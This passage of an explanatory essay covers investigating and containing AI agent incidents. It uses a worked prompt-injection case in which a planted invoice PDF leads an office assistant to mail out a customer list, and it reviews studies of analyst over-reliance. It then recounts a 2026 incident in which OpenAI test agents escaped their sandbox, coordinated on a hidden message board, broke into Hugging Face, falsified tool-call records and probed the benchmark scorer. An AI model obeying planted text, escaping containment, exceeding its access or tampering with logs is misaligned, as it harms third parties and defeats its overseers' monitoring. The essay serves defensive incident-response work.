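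A description can help the reconstructor without telling a person what the activation means. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions were matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple probes still classified the same activations better than the descriptions did. Sinha found a similar gap when predicting whether an agent that had read an attack would obey it. Before the unsafe call, a classifier using the descriptions reached an AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.85 for a probe. A version trained on all the cases reached 0.93 when it also used the step containing the unsafe call, but an analyst can already see the call by then.

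The descriptions can also be false. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that standard training makes the descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but adds more unsupported details. A revised method slowed the growth of these details in three model families while keeping the gain in usefulness. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses another objection, that the verbaliser may just reproduce nearby text. In the invoice session, a description that mentioned customer data might only repeat the PDF, whether or not the assistant was about to obey it.

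There is evidence that the method can recover real information. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word, and recovered the word in most cases by describing how each model's activations differed from the original model's. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* used an unchanged verbaliser on 12 similar models, and its descriptions contained the word at 14% to 27% of positions in the text. An investigator who knows what to look for could use such results, but a single description is a poor basis for explaining an incident. Sinha also found that results based on descriptions changed when the verbaliser ran again, so an analyst should generate several descriptions and check each claim against the trace.

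### An explanation for the hijacked invoice session

Chaduvula and colleagues propose that every explanation come with its supporting evidence and a check on its reliability. For the invoice theft, the company can check the explanation by replaying the session. It restores the session to step 4 in an isolated copy of its systems, with a fake customer list and the same model, instructions and tools. It then runs the assistant 20 times with the original PDF and 20 times with a copy in which a harmless sentence replaces the planted request. The results in the table are illustrative.

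| Part of the explanation | Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The user asked the assistant to pay this month's invoices | The user's message |
| The departing action | At step 5, the assistant searched for the customer list, which neither payment required | The trace |
| The text that prompted it | Halden's PDF asked for the list and supplied the outside address | The observation at step 4, and the same address at step 7 |
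| The replay | The assistant tried to mail the list in 17 of 20 runs with the original PDF and in none of the 20 with the edited one | Logs from the isolated copy |
| What remains uncertain | Who planted the text, whether anything else contributed, and how the model came to treat the text as an instruction | Email records may identify the sender; the replay cannot |

The runs with the original PDF are necessary because they show that the copy can reproduce the theft. Without them, 20 harmless runs might only mean that something in the copy was broken. Even with them, zero thefts in 20 runs is consistent with a true rate as high as about 14%, so more runs would be worthwhile if the conclusion had serious consequences for Halden or the user.

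If the assistant had also mailed the list in most of the edited runs, the planted sentence would not have been necessary for the theft. The analyst would then look for another instruction in the tool descriptions, memory or other messages, and consider overreach if they found none. If the provider had replaced the model since the incident, the replay would test a different agent, and the analyst should state this in the explanation.

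The analyst could summarise the finding as follows: "The assistant mailed the customer list after reading a request planted in Halden's PDF. The user had asked it only to pay invoices. In 20 replays without the planted request, the assistant did not try to mail the list. We do not yet know who wrote the request."

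## Whether explanations improve analysts' decisions

An explanation as detailed as the one for the invoice theft takes time to prepare and read, so the company needs to know whether it leads to better decisions. Researchers have asked whether analysts like an explanation, how much they trust the system, how fast they decide, and how often they decide correctly. An explanation can improve some of these results and worsen others, and correct decisions matter most when the system is wrong.

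Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer from an AI system. Suppose an AI helper labels 100 test alerts as real or false and gets 80 right. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels that analysts accept | 70 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Wrong labels that analysts accept | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 82 of 100 | 84 of 100 |

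The explanations raise accuracy by two percentage points, but over-reliance rises from 40% to 70%. If the six extra mistakes are hijacks that the helper labeled harmless, the company is probably worse off, even though the explanations would look successful in a study that reported only accuracy.

### What practitioners say about explanations

The easiest evidence to collect is opinion, such as the peer feedback Dhanuka and Rastogi gathered on PROVEX. Interviews can show how people use explanations and why speed and trust are hard to interpret.

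*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) includes interviews with fraud analysts who had reviewed transactions in an experiment. One said that explanations could point to parts of the data worth a closer look. Another stopped using them when they made no sense, and worked much faster as a result. A third double-checked them and expected to get faster as trust grew, which might mean checking them less.

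Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed security practitioners about machine-learning tools and their explanations. The participants' tasks included intrusion detection (listed seven times), alert analysis (four), reverse engineering (eight) and vulnerability assessment (eight). Someone taking malware apart may want to see every feature that influenced a detector, while someone with a long queue of alerts may want one fact to check. A display based on their combined answers could suit neither of them.

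### Controlled tests of alert displays

Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested ContextBuddy, an assistant that selects which information about a network alert to show. They had no records of real analysts' work, so they trained it on simulated analysts, programs that had learned to classify alerts by requesting information. For human users, it adds SHAP attributions as evidence for and against each type of attack, but it doesn't recommend an answer.

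The user study had 13 participants, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. They classified four alerts with all the features visible, four with only the features ContextBuddy selected, and four with the option to switch between the two views. Each set of four contained one false alarm, one missed attack, and two alerts that the underlying model had classified correctly.

| Measure | All features | ContextBuddy's selection | Option to switch |
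|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Correct on false alarms | 0% | 53.8% | 0% |
| Correct on missed attacks | 84.6% | 92.3% | 61.5% |
| Average time per alert | 187 s | 142 s | 183 s |
| Trust in the explanations | 5.23 | 4.95 | 4.94 |

Participants were faster and more accurate with ContextBuddy's selection, although they trusted the explanations slightly less. The effect on accuracy was large (*r* = 0.83) and statistically significant, but it amounts to 11 more correct answers out of 52, seven of them on false alarms. Only two different false alarms appeared in the first two conditions, so most of the improvement depends on two alerts.

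The option to switch came last for everyone, so fatigue may have contributed to the poor results. Participants also described the two views as two versions of the assistant, which sometimes disagreed on difficult alerts. All three conditions included SHAP explanations, so the study is evidence for showing less information but doesn't test whether the explanations themselves helped.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation for recommendations from an AI assistant built into security software. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style, and the assistant gave a recommendation for every alert. The counterfactual style told participants what would have changed the recommendation, such as the source address not being on a list of known threats. The hybrid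 style showed a confidence bar and let participants open a written reason.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

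The written reasons were the fastest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Counterfactuals led to more correct decisions but required the most effort. The hybrid led to the most accurate decisions, although its lead over counterfactuals was not statistically significant.

These results help in choosing between explanation styles, but the study had no condition without an explanation, so they can't show that any style was better than none. Rajhans also doesn't report accuracy separately for wrong recommendations. The "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire about how much people trust automation. It doesn't measure calibrated trust, which would mean trusting the copilot when it is right and doubting it when it is wrong. Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, describes the resulting guidelines as preliminary because the study was small.

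A third experiment had no human participants. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, simulated how analysts might respond to confidence scores. If an alert has a probability *p* of being real, closing it has an expected cost of *p* × *C*(miss), and investigating it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*(false alarm). Investigating is therefore the better choice when

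*p* ≥ *C*(false alarm) / (*C*(false alarm) + *C*(miss)).

Chowdhury and Tanvir assumed that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, so an alert is worth investigating if the chance that it is real is above 1/11, or about 9%. By this rule, the invented company should investigate all its alerts, because about 15% of them are real.

They compared this rule, which escalates alerts above 9%, with escalating at 50% on a public set of network traffic. With a random forest as the detector, the lower threshold reduced missed attacks from 27,400 to 77 and increased false alarms from 12,034 to 18,007. Most of this change is expected from such a low threshold. The proposed display also marks alerts between 45% and 55% as highly uncertain and always escalates them, but this never changes a decision because the 9% threshold already escalates them.

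The simulation also assumed that analysts who saw raw confidence scores would wait for a score of 70% before escalating. It can't show whether real analysts would do this, or whether they would follow the 9% rule. Chowdhury and Tanvir have planned a 40-person study to find out.

### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance on AI, and in some experiments they increased it. One possible reason is that an explanation makes a system seem competent whether or not its answer is right. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people also consider how much effort it takes to check the AI's answer. In an earlier experiment, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI explained its estimate by listing the calories in each ingredient. Checking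 the list took about as much work as estimating from scratch, so people had little reason to check.

In a simplified version of this argument, checking is worthwhile if

cost of checking < chance that the AI is wrong × cost of accepting a wrong answer.

Suppose the helper is wrong about 5% of alerts and each mistake creates an extra hour of work for an analyst. Checking its explanations would then save at most three minutes per alert on average, so an analyst might check an explanation that takes one minute to verify but skip one that takes ten.

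Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their theory in five experiments with 731 crowdworkers, who had to choose which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed path highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

The highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance on small and medium mazes (10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares). It reduced over-reliance on 50 by 50 mazes, where solving them alone took much more effort. In other experiments in the series, over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check. For example, a highlighted path takes less effort to follow than a list of directions such as "left, up, right, up". Over-reliance also fell when participants earned more for correct answers.

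This is good evidence that over-reliance is not inevitable, but security alerts differ from the mazes in the experiments, where every wrong explanation contained a visible error. A faithful explanation of a false alarm may contain no visible error, so the analyst has to check it against something else, such as the user's request or a list of approved recipients.

### An AI companion in a working security centre

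*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 core studies and found that only a small subset had evidence from production systems or the field.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-month study in which two doctoral students worked as analysts in a university's security operations centre. They built an AI companion that reads an alert ticket, searches logs, looks up suspicious addresses and drafts a report, but can't change the systems it searches. Other analysts could choose to use it during the last four months. The data cover 108 real tickets from six analysts, three of whom handled 100 of the tickets.

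At first, the companion presented its findings only as text. Analysts doubted the findings even when they were correct, and one insisted on repeating the searches by hand. They used the companion on only three tickets in more than four weeks. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages the companion had consulted. The program that ran the searches captured these images, so the language model couldn't invent them. Analysts used the companion on 105 more tickets by the end of July, and kept at least some of its screenshots in 90% of the reports.

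This fits the theory that people want evidence they can check easily. But the comparison wasn't controlled. There were only three earlier tickets, and the companion's model and instructions also changed during the study.

The analysts used the companion's evidence more often than its judgement. They reused some or all of its text on 98 tickets (91%), but kept its verdict on 72 (67%) and its recommended action on 74 (69%). The companion called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 involved the same kind of network tunnel. Such tunnels look suspicious in isolation but are common at a university where students run their own devices, and the companion had no tool that could provide this context.

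Analysts also caught serious mistakes by the companion. On one ticket, it named a suspicious web domain that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst didn't discover that the domain was invented until they asked where it had come from. On another ticket, the companion treated a malware sample mentioned in the alert's background documentation as if it had been found on the affected computer.

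Banstola and colleagues think these corrections ease the concern about over-reliance. I am more cautious because, judging by their figures, 34 of the 36 changed verdicts became less serious, and analysts accepted all 38 of the companion's harmless verdicts. No independent expert checked the tickets. The analysts may have been right every time, but we can't tell from the study whether they would miss an attack because the companion had called it harmless, which is the most dangerous kind of over-reliance.

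The time savings are also uncertain. The three main users estimated that the companion saved them roughly 30 to 50% of their time. One closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes and recalled taking 15 minutes by hand. Another took 20.6 minutes, which is within this analyst's estimate of 20 to 30 minutes for complex tickets but well above the estimate of 8 minutes for routine ones. The measured times include interruptions, the manual times are estimates, and the analysts chose which tickets to give the companion.

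Analysts used more of the companion's draft reports when they wrote their own instructions for it. A median of 98.2% of the draft matched the final report, compared with 69.8% under the original instructions. The drafts may have suited the analysts better, or the analysts may have become less critical of reports written in their preferred style.

### An alert display for the invoice assistant

None of these studies tested explanations of alerts about AI agents. The controlled studies used network events, simulated security alerts and mazes, and in the field study the alerts were not about the agent, which helped the analysts. The results are still a reasonable starting point for designing a display, which the company would then have to test. The table shows an illustrative alert for step 7 of the hijacked invoice session.

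| Part of the display | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|
| Raw event | `send_mail` is about to send `customers.xlsx` to `records@outside.example` |
| Source | The passage in Halden's PDF that contains the address, next to the user's original request |
| Evidence against an attack | The user has permission to open the customer list, and Halden is a regular supplier |
| Uncertainty | About 15% of this detector's alerts are real; nobody has confirmed whether the user wanted the list sent |
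| Next check | Ask the user, by a route the agent doesn't control |

The alert should show the raw event and its source first because an analyst can verify them in seconds. The program that displays the alert should copy both directly from the log. An AI helper that summarises the session could be misled by text an attacker planted in it, so the summary should link to the original passages and not replace them.

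Evidence against an attack gives the analyst a reason to question the alert. ContextBuddy presents evidence on both sides for this purpose, and Rajhans also recommends doing so, but neither study measured the effect separately. The display should include only facts relevant to the decision. For example, permission to open the list makes a legitimate request more plausible but doesn't show that the user made one.

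A statement of uncertainty is more useful if it identifies the fact that would resolve it. An analyst who reads "Nobody has confirmed the request" can seek confirmation, but "62% confidence" doesn't indicate a next step. In the field study, analysts deleted the companion's stated uncertainty from 26 reports, often because they already had information it lacked. If the display includes a probability, the company should check it against the outcomes of past alerts.

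The full attribution and the counterfactual can stay behind a button, as in Rajhans's hybrid, so that analysts open them only when they need more detail. The display could also record which parts an analyst opened before closing an alert. This would help the company identify which evidence analysts routinely overlook, although opening a panel doesn't prove that an analyst read it.

### Testing the display on wrong alerts

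To find out whether the display helps, the company should compare decisions with and without the explanation. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) provides a good basis for such a test. It randomly assigned 167 security analysts to three groups, each of which reviewed a queue of 25 emails. One group saw the emails in random order, another saw them in an order chosen by an AI agent, and the third saw the agent's order along with its verdicts, brief reasons and information about its accuracy. Comparing the last two groups shows the effect of this added information separately from that of the queue order. The company would need a fourth group, with verdicts but no reasons, to measure what the reasons add.

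The queue should include cases where the detector or helper mistakes legitimate activity for an attack, and cases where it misses a real one. For example, the helper might label a legitimate request to mail the customer list to an auditor as theft, or label a staged hijack as harmless. The company should report analysts' accuracy and time separately for right and wrong verdicts, and collect their opinions afterwards.

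Such a test needs more wrong verdicts than most of these studies contained. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 40% to 20%, the company would need about 80 decisions on wrong verdicts with the explanation and 80 without it. In practice it would need more, because repeated decisions by the same analyst aren't independent. A company with few analysts could spread the test over several months or ask the detector's vendor to run it with several customers.

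## Acting on an alert: containment, evidence and the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

An analyst who receives the alert on step 7 has to act long before anyone can replay the session or fully explain it, and the alert is probably false. The company therefore needs some responses that cause little disruption when an alert is wrong, and a rule for when to use more disruptive ones.

### Five responses and the evidence to save first

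The table lists five responses for the office assistant, from the cheapest and easiest to undo to the most disruptive.

| Response | What it stops | How to undo it | Evidence to save first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a person to approve the call | One action, such as mailing the customer list | Approve the call | The pending call and the passage that supplied the address |
| Pause the session | Everything this session would do next | Resume the session | The text the model has read, its memory and any pending calls |
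| Remove a tool | Every use of `send_mail`, in all sessions | Restore the tool | The tool's version and permissions, and a list of the sessions using it |
| Revoke credentials | Anything that uses the assistant's login, including a stolen copy | Issue new credentials and reconnect the systems that need them | A list of active credentials, what they could open and where they appeared in the logs |
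| Isolate the system | Nearly all contact between the assistant's machine and others | Check or rebuild the machine, then reconnect it | Copies of memory and disk, open connections, and logs from neighbouring systems |

It's important to save the evidence first because responding to the alert can destroy it. For example, restarting a machine erases its memory, and revoking a login may close the sessions an investigator wanted to examine. The copies should be stored somewhere the agent can't change them.

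AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* gives a similar order for automated containment. The software saves the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations, then blocks its credentials, and finally signals any workflows that depend on the agent to switch to a fallback. It blocks the credentials by denying the agent's role every permission, which leaves the role intact for investigators. AWS warns against stopping an agent without revoking its credentials, because the agent could restart with the same identity and permissions.

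This order is weak because the agent may keep running while the software copies its state. If the copy takes a minute, the agent could finish mailing the customer list. The company should pause the session first, preferably between tool calls, since stopping halfway through a payment could leave staff unsure whether the money had moved.

### When a response is worth its cost

Chowdhury and Tanvir's rule for investigating alerts also works for choosing a response. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *C* the cost of a response to a false alarm, and *H* the harm the response prevents if the attack is real. A response pays when the average harm it prevents, *pH*, exceeds the average cost it wastes, (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

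*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

The table applies this to the five responses, with invented costs.

| Response | Cost | Pays above this chance of attack if the harm is $5,000 | If the harm is $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for approval | $2 | 0.04% | 0.0002% |
| Pause the session | $10 | 0.2% | 0.001% |
| Remove a tool | $100 | 2.0% | 0.01% |
| Reset credentials | $1,000 | 16.7% | 0.1% |
| Isolate the system | $20,000 | 80% | 2.0% |

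In the worked example by Abbasi and colleagues, 7.6% of alerts were real. If a theft would cost $5,000, an alert from that detector justifies pausing the session but not resetting credentials. The hypothetical company's detector has a precision of about 15%, which is still slightly too low to justify a reset. Resetting credentials after all 118 monthly alerts would waste $100,000 on the 100 false alarms and prevent at most $90,000 of harm. Pausing the session after every alert would waste only $1,000.

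A pause also gives the analyst time to gather more evidence. A 7.6% chance corresponds to odds of about 0.08 to 1, and the reset requires odds of at least 0.2 to 1. One more piece of evidence would be enough if it were about 2.4 times as common in real attacks as in false alarms. A user's statement that nobody asked for the list to be sent would usually be much stronger evidence.

The harm in the formula should include only the harm that a response would prevent beyond what earlier responses have already prevented. Once a pause has stopped the email, resetting the credentials helps only if the attacker might have obtained them. An alert that arrives after step 7 is too late to stop the email, so a pause is worth less. The estimates of harm will be rough, but the case for pausing doesn't depend much on them. Even if the theft would cost only $500, a $10 pause would be worthwhile whenever the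 probability of an attack is above 2%.

### Who owns the alert

Someone has to make this decision by a deadline, so each alert needs one owner at a time. In the invoice company, the owner could be the analyst on call, who may pause any session or remove a tool without asking anyone. Revoking credentials could be left to the person leading the incident response, because it interrupts other work. The accounts department can say what a late payment would cost, but it shouldn't be able to veto a pause. If an alert passes to another team, the first owner should keep it until someone on that team accepts it.

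The company also needs a default action for when the owner doesn't answer. AWS points out that an agent can keep operating for hours if someone has to quarantine it by hand, and recommends automatic containment above a set severity. It lets people override the system but requires more than one person to approve restoring an agent. The extra approval is sensible because a mistaken pause usually does much less harm than a mistaken restart.

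### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had received an alert two weeks earlier and decided not to stop the test.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Most ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on an isolated environment to contain the agents. The table follows the signals described in OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

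| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | None reported |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a port sweep, a search for open network services | Responders traced it to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the run could continue |
| 4–5 July | An internal software store failed, and monitoring raised an alert | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access; they took the store offline, saved its contents and revoked credentials |
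| 7 July | | Cyber evaluations resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A security tool detected unusual identity-related calls inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
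| 20 July | Credentials in OpenAI's evidence matched ones from the intrusion | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation entirely |

The alert of 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems, which was separate from the intrusion at Hugging Face. While investigating it, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the intruder had used them. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's software store and an outside account that the agents had used. If Hugging Face had found such details by 17 July and the two companies had compared them that day, they might have connected the two incidents three days earlier.

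OpenAI therefore learned of its role only because it detected a different attack. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. This is fair, but a lack of alerts only partly explains the failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* highlights the observation in May and the alert on 27 June, and both times people at OpenAI had seen agents misbehaving.

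### Why nobody connected the signals

One reason was that information didn't reach the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Responders had found the message board by 27 June, but OpenAI says that when it repaired the software store on 5 and 6 July, these leaders didn't know about the board or understand the significance of agents communicating. The agents' behaviour also didn't fit an existing category of incident. It involved the security, safety and model training teams, and OpenAI says it needed clearer ownership across them.

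The port sweep probably looked less serious because it happened during a hacking test, in which an agent is supposed to search for weaknesses. OpenAI doesn't explain why the staff advised against stopping. Responders needed to distinguish attacks on the assigned target from attacks on the systems that ran the test, and they had evidence that the agent was attacking those systems.

The repair in early July dealt with the vulnerability and the credentials but not with the agents' tendency to look for another way out. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July. A company could make the same mistake by revoking a hijacked assistant's login but leaving the planted PDF where the next session would read it.

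Many research jobs had also shared one credential for the software store, so a record of that credential alone couldn't identify which agent had acted. Logging every session under one service account has the same weakness.

The cost rule favours stopping the run on 27 June even if responders had thought a serious incident unlikely. If we use invented figures of $50,000 for the lost time and computing and $10 million for the harm from an escape, stopping would be worthwhile if the chance of an escape were above 0.5%. However, the public knows about this alert only because an intrusion followed. OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts its cyber evaluations had produced without harm, so outsiders can't calculate how often a policy of stopping would have interrupted harmless tests.

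### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now runs language-model monitors on its frontier models during training and evaluation, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors examine the models' written reasoning as well as their actions. Earlier monitoring focused mostly on internal coding agents.

The new rules for people may matter more. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects the teams that are paged to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. In June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would need to show that the alert was a false positive.

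On 19 July, OpenAI took more than five and a half hours from the first alert to begin stopping the runs. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the security tool that had raised the alert. If the notification and the decision had each taken the full 30 minutes, the pause would have come at about 13:03, before the agents read the secrets at 14:43.

OpenAI is also building tools to stop all runs of a given type, and software that ends an evaluation if nobody answers a page. It is defining which behaviours require escalation and who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

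OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because many of the agents openly described in their reasoning what they were doing. But OpenAI tested the monitors with hindsight and gives no false-positive rate. An earlier alert also wouldn't have helped if the staff had again decided to let the run continue.

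### How Hugging Face detected and reconstructed the intrusion

According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through security alerts, and a correlation between several signals exposed the intrusion. The company contained the attack before it knew who was responsible. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day.

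While stopping the attack, Hugging Face recovered logs from an outside computer that the agents had used as a base, and the reconstruction began with those logs. According to Hugging Face's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. They matched the actions with Hugging Face's own logs and used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to decipher most of the encrypted material. Hugging Face says its analysis agents built the timeline, listed the affected credentials and separated real damage from decoy activity in hours instead of days.

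Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved submitting real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which avoided this problem and kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face advises other defenders to vet such a model and have it ready before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly advises security teams not to assume their tools will work on real attack material.

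The 17,600 actions are only those that Hugging Face could recover, so the true number was probably higher. According to SANS's description of its *SEC536* training course, Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure. Rebuilding, the last response in the table, is expensive, and doing it on that scale because of a false alarm would itself be a serious incident.

### What METR inferred about the agents' motives

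Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's answers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reached a different conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

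According to METR, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another. They believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR understands that OpenAI hadn't included this check, so the answers would have passed anyway.

Both motives would lead an agent to the same benchmark files, so Hugging Face could reconstruct the actions accurately and still reach a different conclusion from METR about the reason for them. METR's account is more convincing because METR had the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI's report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Hugging Face didn't need to know the motive to contain the intrusion, but the motive matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would do little to deter agents that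 already had them.

METR's evidence has gaps. METR and OpenAI agreed on the seven questions to investigate, but OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of them. Among other mistakes, the model overlooked a large amount of data and invented differences between two datasets. METR also noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

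The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, with false records of some tool calls. The cases it found were small tests and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out others. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs are different from the transcripts OpenAI gave METR.

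OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough access to alter it. METR thinks material changes were unlikely but can't exclude them. Investigators can put more trust in a copy made at the first alert, before the agent has had time to gain further access.

### How much of this applies to an ordinary company

This case is a poor guide to the risk a company faces from one invoice assistant. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents with reduced safeguards, and the main model had been trained in a way that encouraged persistence. In preliminary experiments, agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI ran these experiments itself, so the result needs independent confirmation, but some reduction is believable.

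The role of impossible tasks may carry over better. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents also joined the board more often when OpenAI let them work for longer. An office assistant can get stuck too, for example when the payment system rejects an invoice. The company could have its monitor check such sessions more often, or end them after a few failed attempts.

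The lessons about handling alerts are the easiest to apply elsewhere, because they don't depend on what the agents could do. A team can test its alert handling with a drill, and AWS recommends testing containment every quarter. The invoice company could stage a hijack on a weekend, using a copy of the assistant with a fake customer list. It would measure how long the owner took to pause the session, check that the saved evidence was enough to replay the session, and confirm that revoked credentials no longer worked. It could also give its forensic model some real attack samples to see whether the model refused to read them.
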